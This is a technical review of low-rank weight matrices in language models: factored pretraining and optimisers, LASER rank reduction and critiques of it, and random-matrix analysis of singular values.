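The freedom to rewrite AB as (AQ)(Q⁻¹B) is harmless in a finished model but causes problems during training. Wei, Moalla and colleagues (2024) found in *Building on Efficient Foundations* that small transformers with factored MLPs had sudden loss spikes at high learning rates and learned slowly at low ones. Janson, Oyallon and Belilovsky (2026) found in *Stabilizing Native Low-Rank LLM Pretraining* that under AdamW, a standard optimiser, the updates to one attention matrix had a spectral norm 10 to 30 times higher with factored weights than with dense ones.

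### Initialisation and weight decay: the 2022 tests on GPT-2

A dense layer usually starts from independent random numbers, scaled to keep the size of activations steady. For a factored layer, spectral initialisation draws such a matrix, truncates its SVD to rank r, and multiplies the singular vectors in each factor by the square roots of the singular values. Earlier work credited its success to the scale of those singular values.

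Kamalakara, Locatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this belief on GPT-2-style models. They factored the two MLP matrices and the joint query, key and value matrix at 62.5% of full rank. In an MLP with a hidden width of 4d, this rank saves only 22% of the parameters.

| Layers and initialisation | Perplexity on LM1B |
|---|---|
| Dense | 37.67 |
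| Factored, ordinary random numbers | 39.60 |
| Factored, spectral | 38.78 |
| Factored, spectral with every singular value set to one | 38.47 |

Setting all the singular values to one did no harm, so their original sizes can't explain the benefit. Kamalakara and colleagues conclude that the directions of the singular vectors matter instead. But in a random matrix those directions are random, so the benefit probably comes from the vectors being orthogonal.

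Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also works differently in a factored layer. Applying it to A and B separately adds the penalty ½(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²). For a given product AB, the smallest possible value of this penalty is the nuclear norm of AB, the sum of its singular values. The penalty therefore pushes small singular values towards zero and can lower the rank further. Frobenius decay avoids this by penalising ‖AB‖², which matches weight decay on a dense layer.

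Halving the learning rate lowered GPT-2's perplexity from 39.20 to 38.78, which counts against one explanation for the success of Frobenius decay, that it keeps the effective step size, η/‖W‖², high. Kamalakara and colleagues propose that ordinary decay does worse because it reduces the effective rank (here the nuclear norm divided by the spectral norm). That fits their image classifier, where the effective rank was 16 with ordinary decay and 40 with Frobenius decay. In the language model, however, the two methods gave almost the same effective rank (205.7 and 206.9) and best perplexity (38.87 and 38.78). Wei and colleagues also saw no clear benefit from Frobenius decay, so it seems to matter little for transformers.

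An experiment by Kamalakara and colleagues gives more direct evidence on whether high rank helps learning. They trained dense language models for 40,000 steps, factored them, and trained the factored models for another 200,000 steps. The resulting models were significantly better than those factored from the start, but the same method did not help their image classifiers.

### Low-rank MLPs at up to 1.3 billion parameters

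Wei and colleagues trained transformers with two-matrix MLPs on RefinedWeb, a corpus of web text. They factored every MLP except the first and left attention dense. A rank of half the model width leaves about 63% of a factored MLP's parameters, and a quarter leaves about 32%. They trained each factored model on the same number of tokens as its dense counterpart, about 20 per parameter of the dense model.

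| Dense model | Dense: training compute (operations) | Dense: loss | 63% kept: compute | 63% kept: extra loss | 32% kept: compute | 32% kept: extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110M | 1.69 × 10¹⁸ | 3.257 | 1.44 × 10¹⁸ | 0.045 | 1.22 × 10¹⁸ | 0.118 |
| 335M | 1.55 × 10¹⁹ | 2.906 | 1.26 × 10¹⁹ | 0.045 | 1.01 × 10¹⁹ | 0.119 |
| 729M | 7.03 × 10¹⁹ | 2.659 | 5.61 × 10¹⁹ | 0.036 | 4.42 × 10¹⁹ | 0.093 |
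| 1,274M | 2.10 × 10²⁰ | 2.523 | 1.66 × 10²⁰ | 0.032 | 1.29 × 10²⁰ | 0.084 |

At the largest size, the 32% version had 744 million parameters and a perplexity of 13.55, compared with 12.46 for the dense model. It trained in 260 hours, while the dense model took 352.

The gap between low-rank and dense models narrows as the models grow. Wei and colleagues describe this as a steeper scaling curve, meaning that loss falls faster with training compute for low-rank models than for dense ones, and they expect low-rank models to perform better at larger scales. However, the trend is based on only four sizes, and the gap did not shrink between the first two. Some narrowing would also be expected if both kinds of model are approaching the same minimum loss, set by the unpredictability of the text. On the other hand, the comparison favours the dense models, because the number of training tokens was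 chosen to suit them.

Low-rank models do better when the saved compute is used to train them on more text. With the same training compute, a 464-million-parameter model with low-rank MLPs and narrower attention reached a perplexity of 14.27, compared with 14.29 for the 729-million-parameter dense model. When Wei and colleagues trained models of these two sizes on the same 300 billion tokens, the dense model had the lower perplexity, at 10.76 compared with 11.61.

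They also tried giving the factored layers temporary help from a dense matrix. In self-guided training, a layer's output is

αWx + (1 − α)A(Bx)

where W is a separate dense matrix that starts out equal to AB. The weight α falls from one to zero over the first half of training, after which W is discarded. In the 335-million-parameter design with 32% of the MLP kept, this lowered perplexity from 20.60 to 19.90. So a high-rank matrix can help a layer learn even if the finished layer doesn't contain one. But the help has a cost in compute, and spending compute on extra text worked almost as well. With the total matched to the dense model's, self-guided training gave 18.75 and more text gave 18.84.

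### Pretraining experiments in 2025 and 2026

*LOST* (2025) describes low-rank pretraining as consistently worse than full-rank training, and *LaX* (2025) notes that purely low-rank designs often lose performance. Many of the proposed remedies don't test whether low-rank weights alone are enough. LOST adds a sparse matrix to each low-rank one, and the sum can have high rank. CoLA puts a nonlinearity between the two thin matrices. GaLore restricts the gradient updates to a low-rank subspace but leaves the weights at full rank.

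The experiments by Janson and colleagues are a more direct test, because they factor every matrix except the embeddings and use no dense helper. Their optimiser, Spectron, first sets all the singular values of each factor's update to one, as the existing optimiser Muon does for dense matrices. It then multiplies the update by

ρ = η / (‖A‖ + ‖B‖ + 1)

where ‖ ‖ is the spectral norm. The product's change is at most ρ‖A‖ + ρ‖B‖ + ρ², which is no more than η when ρ is below one. However lopsided the factors become, W can't jump.

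A 454-million-parameter factored model trained with Spectron reached the same validation loss as a 780-million-parameter dense model trained with Muon on equal compute. The factored model's perplexity was 12.11 with Spectron, 13.70 with self-guided training and 14.57 with plain AdamW. Spectron also beat both alternatives when only the MLP layers were factored. Much of the apparent performance loss from low rank in earlier work may therefore have been due to poor optimisation.

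The result is weaker evidence for MLP down projections than for the other matrices. Janson and colleagues set each rank to a quarter of the matrix's input width. A down projection takes its input from the wide hidden layer, so in these models its rank is about two-thirds of the maximum, and factoring it saves only about 8% of its parameters. The up and gate projections have a quarter of full rank. In a smaller model, raising the ratio of rank to input width from 0.25 to 0.4 lowered the loss from 3.084 to 3.028, below the dense model's 3.070, but a ratio of 0.4 does not restrict the down projection's rank.

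Janson and colleagues also fitted scaling laws to 39 runs with models of 47 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The best model size grew as compute to the power 0.479, against 0.49 in the standard law for dense models. From this they estimate that low-rank models could cut inference compute by up to 50% at a training budget of 10²⁶ operations. That figure deserves little weight, because their largest budget was below 4 × 10¹⁹ operations and the formula, 1 − 1/C^0.011, gives a different answer if compute C is counted in different units. In units of 10¹⁵ operations, the saving would be 24%. At equal compute, their factored training also still takes longer than dense training, because dense multiplication has better-optimised software.

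### Preparing a dense model for truncation

A middle course is to train a dense model normally and then move it towards low rank before cutting. Qin, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Rank Prehab*, fine-tune the model with an added penalty on each whitened matrix WS, the one SVD-LLM truncates:

loss + λ Σ (‖WS‖₊² / ‖WS‖²)

Here ‖ ‖₊ is the nuclear norm, and the sum runs over the matrices. They call the ratio "stable rank", although it differs from the usual quantity of that name. Like effective rank, the ratio falls as a few singular values come to dominate. For LLaMA-7B, preparation used 256 WikiText-2 samples and took about ten minutes on one GPU. The "recovered" models in the table were fine-tuned further on Alpaca after truncation.

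| LLaMA-7B perplexity | 20% removed | 40% removed | 60% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2, SVD-LLM | 7.94 | 13.73 | 66.62 |
| WikiText-2, Prehab and SVD-LLM | 7.03 | 11.12 | 46.75 |
| C4, SVD-LLM | 15.84 | 75.42 | 471.83 |
| C4, Prehab and SVD-LLM | 36.64 | 118.24 | 298.59 |
| C4, SVD-LLM, recovered | 12.23 | 15.63 | 26.26 |
| C4, Prehab and SVD-LLM, recovered | 10.99 | 13.67 | 23.60 |

Without recovery, Prehab improved perplexity on the text it had trained on but made it much worse on C4 at the two milder cuts. Qin and colleagues attribute this to mild overfitting, but "mild" seems too weak for a perplexity that more than doubled. Prehab's advantage on C4 after recovery is more encouraging, but the comparison lacks a model with the same extra fine-tuning and no rank penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed.

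The image results are stronger. After 60% of the parameters in its compressed blocks were removed, the image classifier ViT-B reached 48.1% accuracy with Prehab and 28.4% without it. After recovery, the figures were 59.0% and 50.1%. The intact model scored 81.1%. A penalty a hundred times stronger raised accuracy at 80% removal (13.7% against 2.9%) but lowered it by 16 points at 40%, so the right strength depends on how many parameters will be removed.

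Iterative singular value thresholding reduces the rank during training instead. After a gradient step, the algorithm computes each matrix's SVD, sets the small singular values to zero, and continues training. In its simplest form, the rank constraint is "soft", and the truncation minimises half the squared distance from the current weights plus a fixed penalty λ for each component kept. Removing a component of size σ adds σ²/2 to this objective and saves λ, so it lowers the objective when σ is below √(2λ). Shumaylov, Tsiaras and Stylianou (2025), in *On Information Geometry and Iterative Optimization in Model Compression*, prove that such a procedure converges for neural networks. They argue that the choice of truncation matters most if the model will be used as it is, whereas ease of further training matters more if it will be fine-tuned. They report that softer rank reduction improved existing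 methods at fixed compression rates. But when Wei and colleagues lowered the rank step by step during pretraining, their smallest model finished at a perplexity of 29.35, slightly worse than the 29.22 from using the low rank throughout.

An optimiser can also encourage low rank throughout pretraining. *NuMuon* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) modifies Muon so that each update uses only the leading k singular directions. This does not restrict the rank of the weights, but it concentrates their singular values in fewer directions. In models of 0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters, training converged about as well as with Muon, and perplexity at a fixed compression setting was up to 55.9% better.

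### Why failed truncation doesn't show that a task needs high rank

The cleanest comparison between truncating a matrix to low rank and training one at low rank uses lenses, which are a smaller problem than a whole MLP. A lens is a learned map from an activation inside a model to a guess at the model's final next-token prediction. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for lenses trained on GPT-2 Small, each consisting mainly of the identity matrix plus a learned 768 by 768 matrix. The learned matrix was far from low rank, with its best rank-64 approximation holding only 59% of its energy. Truncating the final-layer lens to rank 64 raised its error (the KL divergence from the model's own prediction) by 54%, whereas a lens trained at rank 64 from the start had an error within 7% of the full-rank lens's.

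So a good rank-64 solution existed, but truncating the full-rank solution didn't produce it. The two matrices only have to agree on the activations GPT-2 produces and can differ greatly on other inputs. Pettyjohn and colleagues used plain truncation, so an activation-aware version might have narrowed the gap.

Whole models seem to behave similarly. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) compared full-rank training with five methods described as low-rank, in models of 60 to 350 million parameters. The methods reached different solutions even when their perplexities were close. Interpolating between the weights of two models trained by different methods crossed a region of high loss, and the low-rank models' activations diverged from the full-rank model's, especially in later layers. Such a loss barrier can also separate two dense models with different random initialisations,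 so the barrier alone doesn't show that low rank caused the difference. But the results do mean that a low-rank model with good perplexity needn't resemble a truncated dense one.

The damage from truncating a dense model is therefore poor evidence that language modelling needs high-rank MLPs. Better evidence would be a low-rank model that still performed worse than a dense one despite good optimisation and plenty of data. The 300-billion-token comparison by Wei and colleagues provides some evidence of this kind, but their low-rank model also had fewer parameters, which would be a handicap at any rank. When Janson and colleagues halved their rank ratio to 0.125, perplexity in a 94-million-parameter design rose from 20.26 to 42.65. Even that increase could partly be an optimisation failure, and nobody has yet compared low-rank and dense training at the scale of a frontier model.

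## Can removing components make a model more accurate?

Truncation usually lowers a model's accuracy, but in December 2023 Sharma and colleagues reported that truncating one well-chosen MLP matrix can raise a model's score on a test, sometimes by a lot. They named the method LASER (layer-selective rank reduction) and interpreted the gains as denoising, meaning that the trailing components had obscured knowledge held in the leading ones. The gains hold up on held-out questions, but later work suggests that many of them come from a change in the form of the model's answers.

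### How LASER chooses a matrix

A LASER intervention has three settings: the matrix type τ (for example, an up projection or an attention query matrix), the layer ℓ, counted from 0, and the fraction ρ of the maximum rank to keep. LASER replaces the chosen matrix with its truncated SVD, without retraining or changing the rest of the model. In GPT-J, the settings (up projection, 27, 0.01) keep about 40 of the 4,096 components in the last layer's up projection. (Sharma and colleagues describe this as rank 4, which doesn't match ρ = 0.01.) The aim is to improve accuracy, since the matrix holds only about 1% of the model's parameters and truncating it saves little memory.

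The main search tries seven values of ρ, from 0.9 down to 0.01, on both MLP matrices in every layer, which makes 392 candidates for GPT-J. Sharma and colleagues score each candidate on 20% of a task's labelled examples, pick the most accurate, and report its accuracy on the other 80%. Because the final test uses fresh examples, picking the best of hundreds of candidates doesn't inflate the result. But the search needs labels, about 13,000 for the largest task. Sharma and colleagues first described LASER in the abstract as requiring no additional parameters or data, then changed "no" to "minimal" in the later version.

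### Results on eight tasks

Most of the analysis uses GPT-J and CounterFact, a set of facts, such as a person's mother tongue, written as sentences to complete. Truncating one matrix raised accuracy from 13.1% to 24.0%. Among questions the model already got right, the share it answered correctly in every paraphrase rose by about 25 percentage points. Truncating an up projection raised perplexity on held-out text from the Pile, GPT-J's training corpus, from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating a down projection raised it to 4.9.

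| Task | GPT-J: accuracy | GPT-J: loss | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Llama 2 7B: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact (complete a fact) | 13.1% → 24.0% | 5.78 → 5.05 | 35.6% → 37.6% | 3.61 → 3.49 |
| WikidataQA (complete a fact) | 51.8% → 65.9% | 3.52 → 2.86 | 59.5% → 62.0% | 2.40 → 2.31 |
| HotPotQA (open questions) | 19.6% → 19.5% | 3.40 → 3.39 | 16.5% → 17.2% | 3.15 → 2.97 |
| FEVER (true or false) | 50.2% → 56.2% | 1.24 → 1.27 | 59.3% → 64.5% | 1.02 → 0.91 |
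| TruthfulQA (true or false) | 54.9% → 55.6% | 1.02 → 1.01 | 50.5% → 56.2% | 0.95 → 1.04 |
| Bios Gender (male or female) | 70.9% → 97.5% | 3.86 → 4.20 | 75.5% → 88.4% | 3.48 → 2.93 |
| Bios Profession (eight options) | 75.6% → 82.1% | 4.64 → 4.91 | 85.0% → 86.7% | 4.19 → 4.05 |
| Epistemic reasoning (two options) | 37.1% → 38.3% | 0.74 → 0.62 | 44.8% → 63.4% | 0.78 → 0.73 |

They also tested RoBERTa, an older 12-layer model that fills in masked words. Across the three models, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, stayed level in one and fell slightly in one, GPT-J on HotPotQA. Most of these tasks test factual recall or simple classification, although the paper's title refers to reasoning. Many of the baselines are also low. GPT-J's original score on FEVER, for example, is no better than chance. Llama 2, a stronger model than GPT-J, gained 2.0 and 2.5 points on the two fact-completion tasks, while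 GPT-J gained 10.9 and 14.1.

No single truncation worked for every task. GPT-J's best setting for TruthfulQA kept 80% of the rank in layer 7, while its best for CounterFact kept 1% in layer 27. LASER therefore produces a separate model for each task, and it can't improve a model for general use, where the questions aren't known in advance.

In six of the 24 cases, accuracy rose while the loss got worse. The most striking case is GPT-J on Bios Gender. Accuracy there depends only on which of the words "male" and "female" gets the higher probability, whereas the loss depends on the probability of the correct word among all possible next words. Truncation raised the loss from 3.86 to 4.20, which means the typical probability of the correct word fell from 2.1% to 1.5%. Yet the model gave the correct word the higher probability of the two far more often.

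Sharma and colleagues also truncated several layers together, searching greedily from the last layer backwards, and report 29.2% on CounterFact. They label this top-10 accuracy, meaning that the answer was among the ten most likely tokens, but they also call it a 5.2-point improvement on 24.0%, which is a top-1 figure. The label is probably a mistake, because the comparison only makes sense if both figures are top-1. The later version of the paper still has the label, so the single-matrix result is safer to rely on.

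### Why late MLP layers gained and early ones lost

On CounterFact, truncating GPT-J's MLP matrices hurt performance in the early layers and began to help at around layer 20, most clearly in the up projections. Large cuts in the rank of the attention matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement. All eight of Llama 2's best settings were in layers 24 to 30 of its 32 layers. The pattern isn't universal, since five of RoBERTa's eight best settings were in its first four layers.

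Sharma and colleagues leave open why removing components from late layers can improve accuracy. Part of the reason must be that errors from early layers build up through the later blocks. The last MLP layer adds its output just before the model chooses a word, so damage there can only change the relative scores of candidate words. That explains why late layers are safer to cut, but accuracy can improve only if the layer's output was raising the scores of wrong answers before the cut.

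One of their side experiments supports this. Removing a late layer could give better results than leaving it intact, though truncating it was better still. Some of the benefit must therefore come from weakening the layer. Setting the smallest individual weights to zero, instead of dropping components, gave a similar improvement on CounterFact. The singular value decomposition may be a convenient way to weaken a late MLP layer but not essential to the effect.

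### The denoising account

To find out which facts benefit from truncation, Sharma and colleagues counted how often each subject appears with the correct answer in the Pile. Accuracy improved most on the rarest pairs. They infer that truncation makes weakly learned facts accessible. A subject and its answer can appear in the same text without the fact that connects them, so the count only roughly measures how often the fact appeared in the training data.

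Sharma and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, keeping only the trailing components. For "Paul Citroen is a native speaker of", the leading components gave the correct answer, "Dutch", the trailing ones gave "French", and the full matrix gave "the". In other examples, the trailing components gave "Pakistan" instead of "Mumbai" as a man's origin, or a common word such as "of". They propose that the two groups of components support conflicting answers, and that this conflict leads the full matrix to produce a generic word.

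Made-up scores show how this could work. Suppose the leading components add 3 to the score of "Dutch" and 2 to "the", while the trailing ones add 3 to "French" and 2 to "the". With either group alone, a language would score highest, but together they give "the" a score of 4 and each language 3. In GPT-J, the effects of the two groups don't simply add, because the matrix that the search selected for CounterFact is an up projection, whose output passes through the nonlinearity φ.

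The choice of examples also weakens this evidence. Sharma and colleagues examined questions that the model got wrong before truncation and right afterwards. The trailing components were therefore certain to be harmful on those questions, so it's unsurprising that they give wrong answers alone. It is more informative that the wrong answers were often of the right type, which pure noise would not produce. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) likewise found structure in a Llama model's smallest components. Their directions overlapped with eigenvectors of the activations' covariance matrix in every type of weight matrix except the attention output matrix.

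The gains were at least systematic. Once truncation corrected the model's answer to a question, the answer stayed correct at deeper levels of truncation, until accuracy dipped with 99.95% of the rank removed. Random changes in the answers would not produce this pattern, though they could explain some of the single-task gains that Chavan and colleagues found.

### A theory of where generic words are stored

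Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024), in *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*, explain the generic words without assuming that the model has learned anything wrong. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences in which a trigger token is followed half the time by an answer and half the time by a fixed "noise" token, like "the" after "in". The answer differs between sequences, so the model has to find it earlier in the text.

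The trained model gave the noise token a probability of about 0.5, matching the data. When Chen and colleagues removed the second MLP layer, the probability of the correct answer rose to about 0.98. The MLP had learned to predict the noise token, while attention had learned to look up the answer.

The paper's first theorem explains why the MLP learns to predict the noise token before attention does, using a simplified model with one attention layer and a linear MLP. Let α be the probability of the noise token, N the number of other tokens, and η the MLP's learning rate. After one gradient step, the MLP raises the noise token's score above the rest by about ηα. At the same learning rate, the increase from attention is smaller by a factor of N, and attention needs on the order of N training sequences to learn it reliably. The MLP learns faster because its only input is the trigger, so every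 occurrence of the noise token pushes its weights in the same direction, while the changing answers push them in different directions.

Another theorem shows how truncation can remove such a habit. It concerns a single matrix that has to store the answers and the noise together, as happens in a model with no MLP. In the following example there are two inputs, whose correct answers are A and B, but in the training data "the" follows either input 30% of the time. These scores reproduce that behaviour:

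```
        input 1   input 2
A         3.00     -5.15
B        -5.15      3.00
the       2.15      2.15
```

Applying softmax to the scores for input 1 gives A a probability of 70% and "the" 30%. The matrix has singular values of 8.15 and 3.72. Its leading component contains the difference between the two inputs, and its trailing component contains what they have in common, including the high score for "the". Truncating to rank one removes the trailing component and leaves input 1 with scores of 4.08, −4.08 and 0, which give A a probability of 98% and "the" 2%.

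The full matrix matched its training data, in which "the" did follow 30% of the time. Truncation made it fit that data less well but improved its direct answers, which would explain why GPT-J's perplexity and its accuracy on CounterFact both rose. However, the theorem doesn't cover the MLP matrices of a trained language model, where generic words are not guaranteed to depend on the smallest components. If the shared part of the example had been the larger one, truncation would have kept "the" and lost the answers.

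### Hidden knowledge or different phrasing?

Chen and colleagues give an example from Pythia-1B, an open model. Given "Madrid is located in", the model assigned "the" a probability of 0.499 and "Spain" 0.079. After LASER, the probabilities were 0.027 for "the" and 0.300 for "Spain". But the intact model's full continuation was "Madrid is located in the north of Spain", so it already produced the country's name, and truncation only made the name appear sooner. The intact model also produced "Spain" when the prompt was changed to "Madrid is located in the country of".

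Single-token scoring may explain part of GPT-J's gain on CounterFact. Sharma and colleagues scored only one generated token, so an answer starting with "the" counted as wrong however it might have continued. Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens on the same task, and it gained only 2.0 points. But the scoring can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-J could also generate ten tokens on WikidataQA and gained 14.1 points.

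In *Compress to Impress*, a follow-up that shares LASER's first author, Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) also attribute much of the effect to format. They replaced the full search with a gradient test on 100 labelled examples. It uses the derivative of the loss with respect to each singular value, uᵢᵀGvᵢ, much like the estimate in Zero Sum SVD but without the activation weighting. For each matrix, they add up the negative derivatives among the last twenty components, and they truncate only the five matrices with the most negative totals. As published, the rule seems to have its sign reversed, because a negative derivative means that shrinking the component would raise the loss, though the code may use the opposite convention. With gradients from the full 20% validation split, the shortlist matched the accuracy of the full search on four of GPT-J's eight tasks, but it reached only 81.0%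 on Bios Gender, compared with 97.5% for the full search. Gradients from a random 100 examples in that split gave the same five matrices. Sreeram and colleagues conclude that adaptation depends mostly on prompting style, which a few examples are enough to show, and this is a different claim from the recovery of rare facts.

### When the gain may come from always giving one answer

Llama 2's accuracy on epistemic reasoning rose from 44.8% to 63.4%, the largest gain in the original study on any task resembling logic. The task is to determine whether one sentence about what people believe follows from another. GPT-J and RoBERTa both scored 37.1% before truncation. In the follow-up by Sreeram and colleagues, the best truncated version of GPT-J scored 62.9%.

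Those two numbers add up to exactly 100%. The most likely explanation is that 62.9% of the test examples have the same label, and that truncation switched GPT-J from always giving the less common label to always giving the more common one. Neither paper reports how often the models gave each answer, so this is an inference. If it's right, Llama 2's 63.4% is only half a point better than always giving the more common label, and is not evidence of improved reasoning.

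It would also change how the follow-up's other innovation, which splits a matrix into blocks of consecutive rows and truncates each block separately, compares with LASER. With a full search, this method raised GPT-J's average gain over the intact model from LASER's 8.2 points to 11.9. Epistemic reasoning accounts for about 85% of that increase, and the average improvement over LASER on the other seven tasks is 0.6 points. The fast version, which needs about a fiftieth of LASER's computation, averages 0.95 points more than LASER across all eight tasks but 2.3 points less when epistemic reasoning is excluded.

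### Extensions to tensors and other models

Several groups have tried to remove noise from more than one matrix at a time. *TRAWL* (Luo, Patel and colleagues, 2024) stacks a layer's two MLP matrices into a tensor and approximates it with a sum of rank-one tensors. On WikidataQA, GPT-J reached 68.1% with TRAWL and 65.9% with LASER, while RoBERTa reached 43.5% with TRAWL and 30.7% with LASER. On the other two tasks, TRAWL was within a point of LASER.

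Decomposing all of GPT-J's MLP layers together significantly reduced its accuracy. In RoBERTa, Luo and colleagues decomposed a third of the MLP layers at a time. WikidataQA accuracy fell from 28.0% to 0.2% when they decomposed the first third and to 4.2% for the middle third, but rose to 31.5% for the last. On Bios Profession, decomposing even the last third lowered accuracy by about a point. So the benefit doesn't extend to a whole model, and a company can't expect to save memory and gain accuracy together.

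*Low-Rank Tensor Approximation of Weights in Large Language Models* (2026) reshapes single matrices from GPT-J's last layer into tensors and compares the result with LASER on 500 TruthfulQA items. The tensor version scored 56.4% and LASER 56.0%, a difference of two items. When both MLP matrices were truncated, LASER was ahead by the same margin. The paper describes these differences as directional and not statistically significant. The tensor version had less than half of LASER's error in the weights but about the same accuracy, so approximating the original matrix more closely brought no clear benefit. *TensorLLM* (2025) applies the denoising idea to attention weights.

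Small models fine-tuned for a task seem to gain little from removing components. In the student project *Extending Applications of Layer Selecting Rank Reduction*, Alappat tried about 50 interventions on a BERT model trained for three tasks. The best one for classifying the sentiment of film reviews raised accuracy from 50.8% to 51.3%, or about six more sentences classified correctly, on the same data used to compare the interventions. Combining several interventions lowered accuracy to 49.3%.

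Truncation can also guide fine-tuning. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) uses a truncated copy of each matrix to decide which weights to train. With Llama 2 7B on arithmetic, copies that kept the leading components worked better than copies that kept the trailing ones or a random selection. This supports the view that the leading components matter for the task, but it doesn't test whether removing the others helps.

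### Newer models and worked examples

The extensions from 2025 and 2026 that measure LASER-style accuracy gains still use RoBERTa or GPT-J, which dates from 2021. Chen and colleagues ran the best test on newer models and on a task that clearly needs reasoning. They applied LASER to MLP layers in Phi-3 and two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, then measured accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) with one to eight worked examples in the prompt.

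| GSM8K accuracy, intact → truncated | 1 example | 2 examples | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 56.0% → 66.1% | 72.2% → 74.4% | 78.2% → 77.0% | 82.7% → 82.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.7% → 46.1% | 50.0% → 50.7% | 57.6% → 55.9% | 56.0% → 53.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.6% → 73.6% | 74.7% → 75.6% | 78.5% → 77.7% | 79.7% → 77.0% |

Truncation helped all three models when the prompt contained one or two worked examples and hurt all three when it contained four or eight. Each model scored highest when intact. Chen and colleagues suggest that truncation promotes reasoning by removing spurious associations. The results fit better with the explanation that it helps models answer in the expected format, because worked examples also show a model how to answer, and truncation stopped helping once there were enough of them. Adding a second example raised Phi-3's accuracy by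 16 points, while truncating the model and keeping one example raised it by 10.

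## Do the smallest components carry anything the model needs?

LASER's gains suggest that the trailing components of a matrix can be useless or even harmful, but Hsu and colleagues measured a 4.9% drop in a fine-tuned BERT, which suggests that a model can depend on them. Random matrix theory can also help answer the question, because it predicts the spectra of matrices with random entries. A network's weights start out random, so the parts of a trained matrix's spectrum that no longer look random must have changed during training.

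### The spectrum of a random matrix

*An introduction to random matrix theory* (2017) describes the general method. A researcher chooses a null model, a kind of random matrix with none of the information of interest, and calculates how likely it is to produce each feature of a spectrum. A feature that the null model would almost never produce counts as evidence of information.

For weight matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the null spectrum. Let W be an m by n matrix with m ≤ n, whose entries are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation s. If the matrix is large, nearly all its singular values lie between two edges:

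σ₋ = s√n (1 − √(m/n)) and σ₊ = s√n (1 + √(m/n))

Between the edges, the density of singular values is

p(σ) = √((σ₊² − σ²)(σ² − σ₋²)) / (π m s² σ)

The edges depend on the matrix's shape. In a square matrix, the lower edge is zero and the density is highest there, so a random square matrix has many components that do almost nothing. An MLP matrix with a hidden layer four times the model width has m/n = 1/4. For a random matrix of that shape, the edges are at 0.5 and 1.5 times s√n, so the smallest component is a third the size of the largest.

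Makelov and colleagues found that the smallest singular values of GPT-2 Small's MLP matrices are mostly well above zero. Random matrices of the same shape also have this property, so the finding isn't evidence that the model uses those components.

### Treating the small components as noise

Early work found signs of learning only in the largest components. In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) found that large parts of the spectrum stayed random even in fully trained networks. The singular vectors also looked random, except those with the largest singular values. They concluded that learned information may be concentrated only in the largest components.

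That suggests truncating by dropping every component below the upper edge. *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory* (2023) reports that this can remove small singular values without lowering a network's accuracy. One numerical check adds five components, with sizes from 30 to 70, to a 3,000 by 3,000 random matrix whose upper edge is 2. Truncating the sum at the edge recovers the five components with a spectral-norm error of about 1. In *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025) also model each weight matrix as signal plus noise. They judge a threshold by how closely the singular vectors of the full matrix match those of the signal.

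If the signal is independent of the noise, it can only strengthen the matrix's response to an input. Suppose W₀ is a random up projection and training adds a component θuvᵀ that has nothing to do with it. For the input direction v,

‖Wv‖² ≈ ‖W₀v‖² + θ²

because u and W₀v are nearly at right angles. A strong enough signal pushes a singular value above the upper edge, but no independent signal should push one below the lower edge.

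### Departures at both ends

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow later found singular values beyond both edges in language models. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, they examined BERT, Pythia 410M and Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether the outlying components reflected learning, they ran text through each model and computed the covariance matrix of each layer's inputs. Its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are orthogonal directions along which the inputs vary without being correlated. The overlap of component k is the best match between its input direction and any of these:

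Oₖ = max over j of |vₖ · fⱼ|

In the 768 dimensions of BERT's residual stream, a random direction would have an overlap of about 0.12. In the up projection of BERT's block 10, components beyond either edge had overlaps above 0.5, and those between the edges had much lower ones. The other two models showed this pattern in some matrices:

| Where components depart from the law and overlap with the inputs, block 10 | Pythia 410M | Llama 3.1 8B |
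|---|---|---|
| Up projection | Both ends | Both ends |
| Gate projection | None in this model | Both ends |
| Down projection | Both ends | Not at the small end |
| Key and value | Large end | Both ends |
| Query | Large end | Large end |
| Attention output | Neither | Neither |

In block 10 of Pythia, the leading components of every type of matrix had begun to align with the inputs after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, but the smallest components of the down projection gained substantial overlap with the inputs only in the later stages of training. The overlap also increased greatly in those stages for the smallest components of the up projection. Staats and colleagues suggest that the model may be learning more sophisticated concepts by then, but they did not examine what any of these components represent.

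The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because Oₖ takes the best match among all the eigenvectors, including those along which the inputs barely vary. Gradients along these directions are small, so they would do little to counteract weight decay, which could shrink the weights there. That would also create small components that line up with eigenvectors, and removing them would be harmless.

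The positions of the edges are also uncertain, because Staats and colleagues set s from each trained matrix's variance, which the large outliers inflate. If those outliers held 20% of the squared norm, both edges would be about 12% too high, and some ordinary components would appear to fall below the lower edge. But a misplaced edge wouldn't explain the overlap.

### Why the matrix's shape matters

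Staats and colleagues explain the small outliers by the shape of the matrices. A random square matrix already maps many input directions almost to zero. Training enlarges a few components, and most of the others stay negligible. In a non-square matrix, every component starts with a sizeable singular value, so training can also change the balance between directions by shrinking some components.

For example, in an up projection with a hidden layer of width 4d, a typical input direction v of length one gives an output of length s√n at random initialisation. If training reduces that length to 0.2 s√n, the smallest singular value is at most 0.2 s√n, because it cannot exceed the output length for any unit input. The other singular values are still about 0.5 s√n or more, so the shrunken component is clearly separated from the rest, and its input direction is close to v. In a square matrix, the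 same change would be hard to detect, because v would mix with the many directions whose responses were already near zero.

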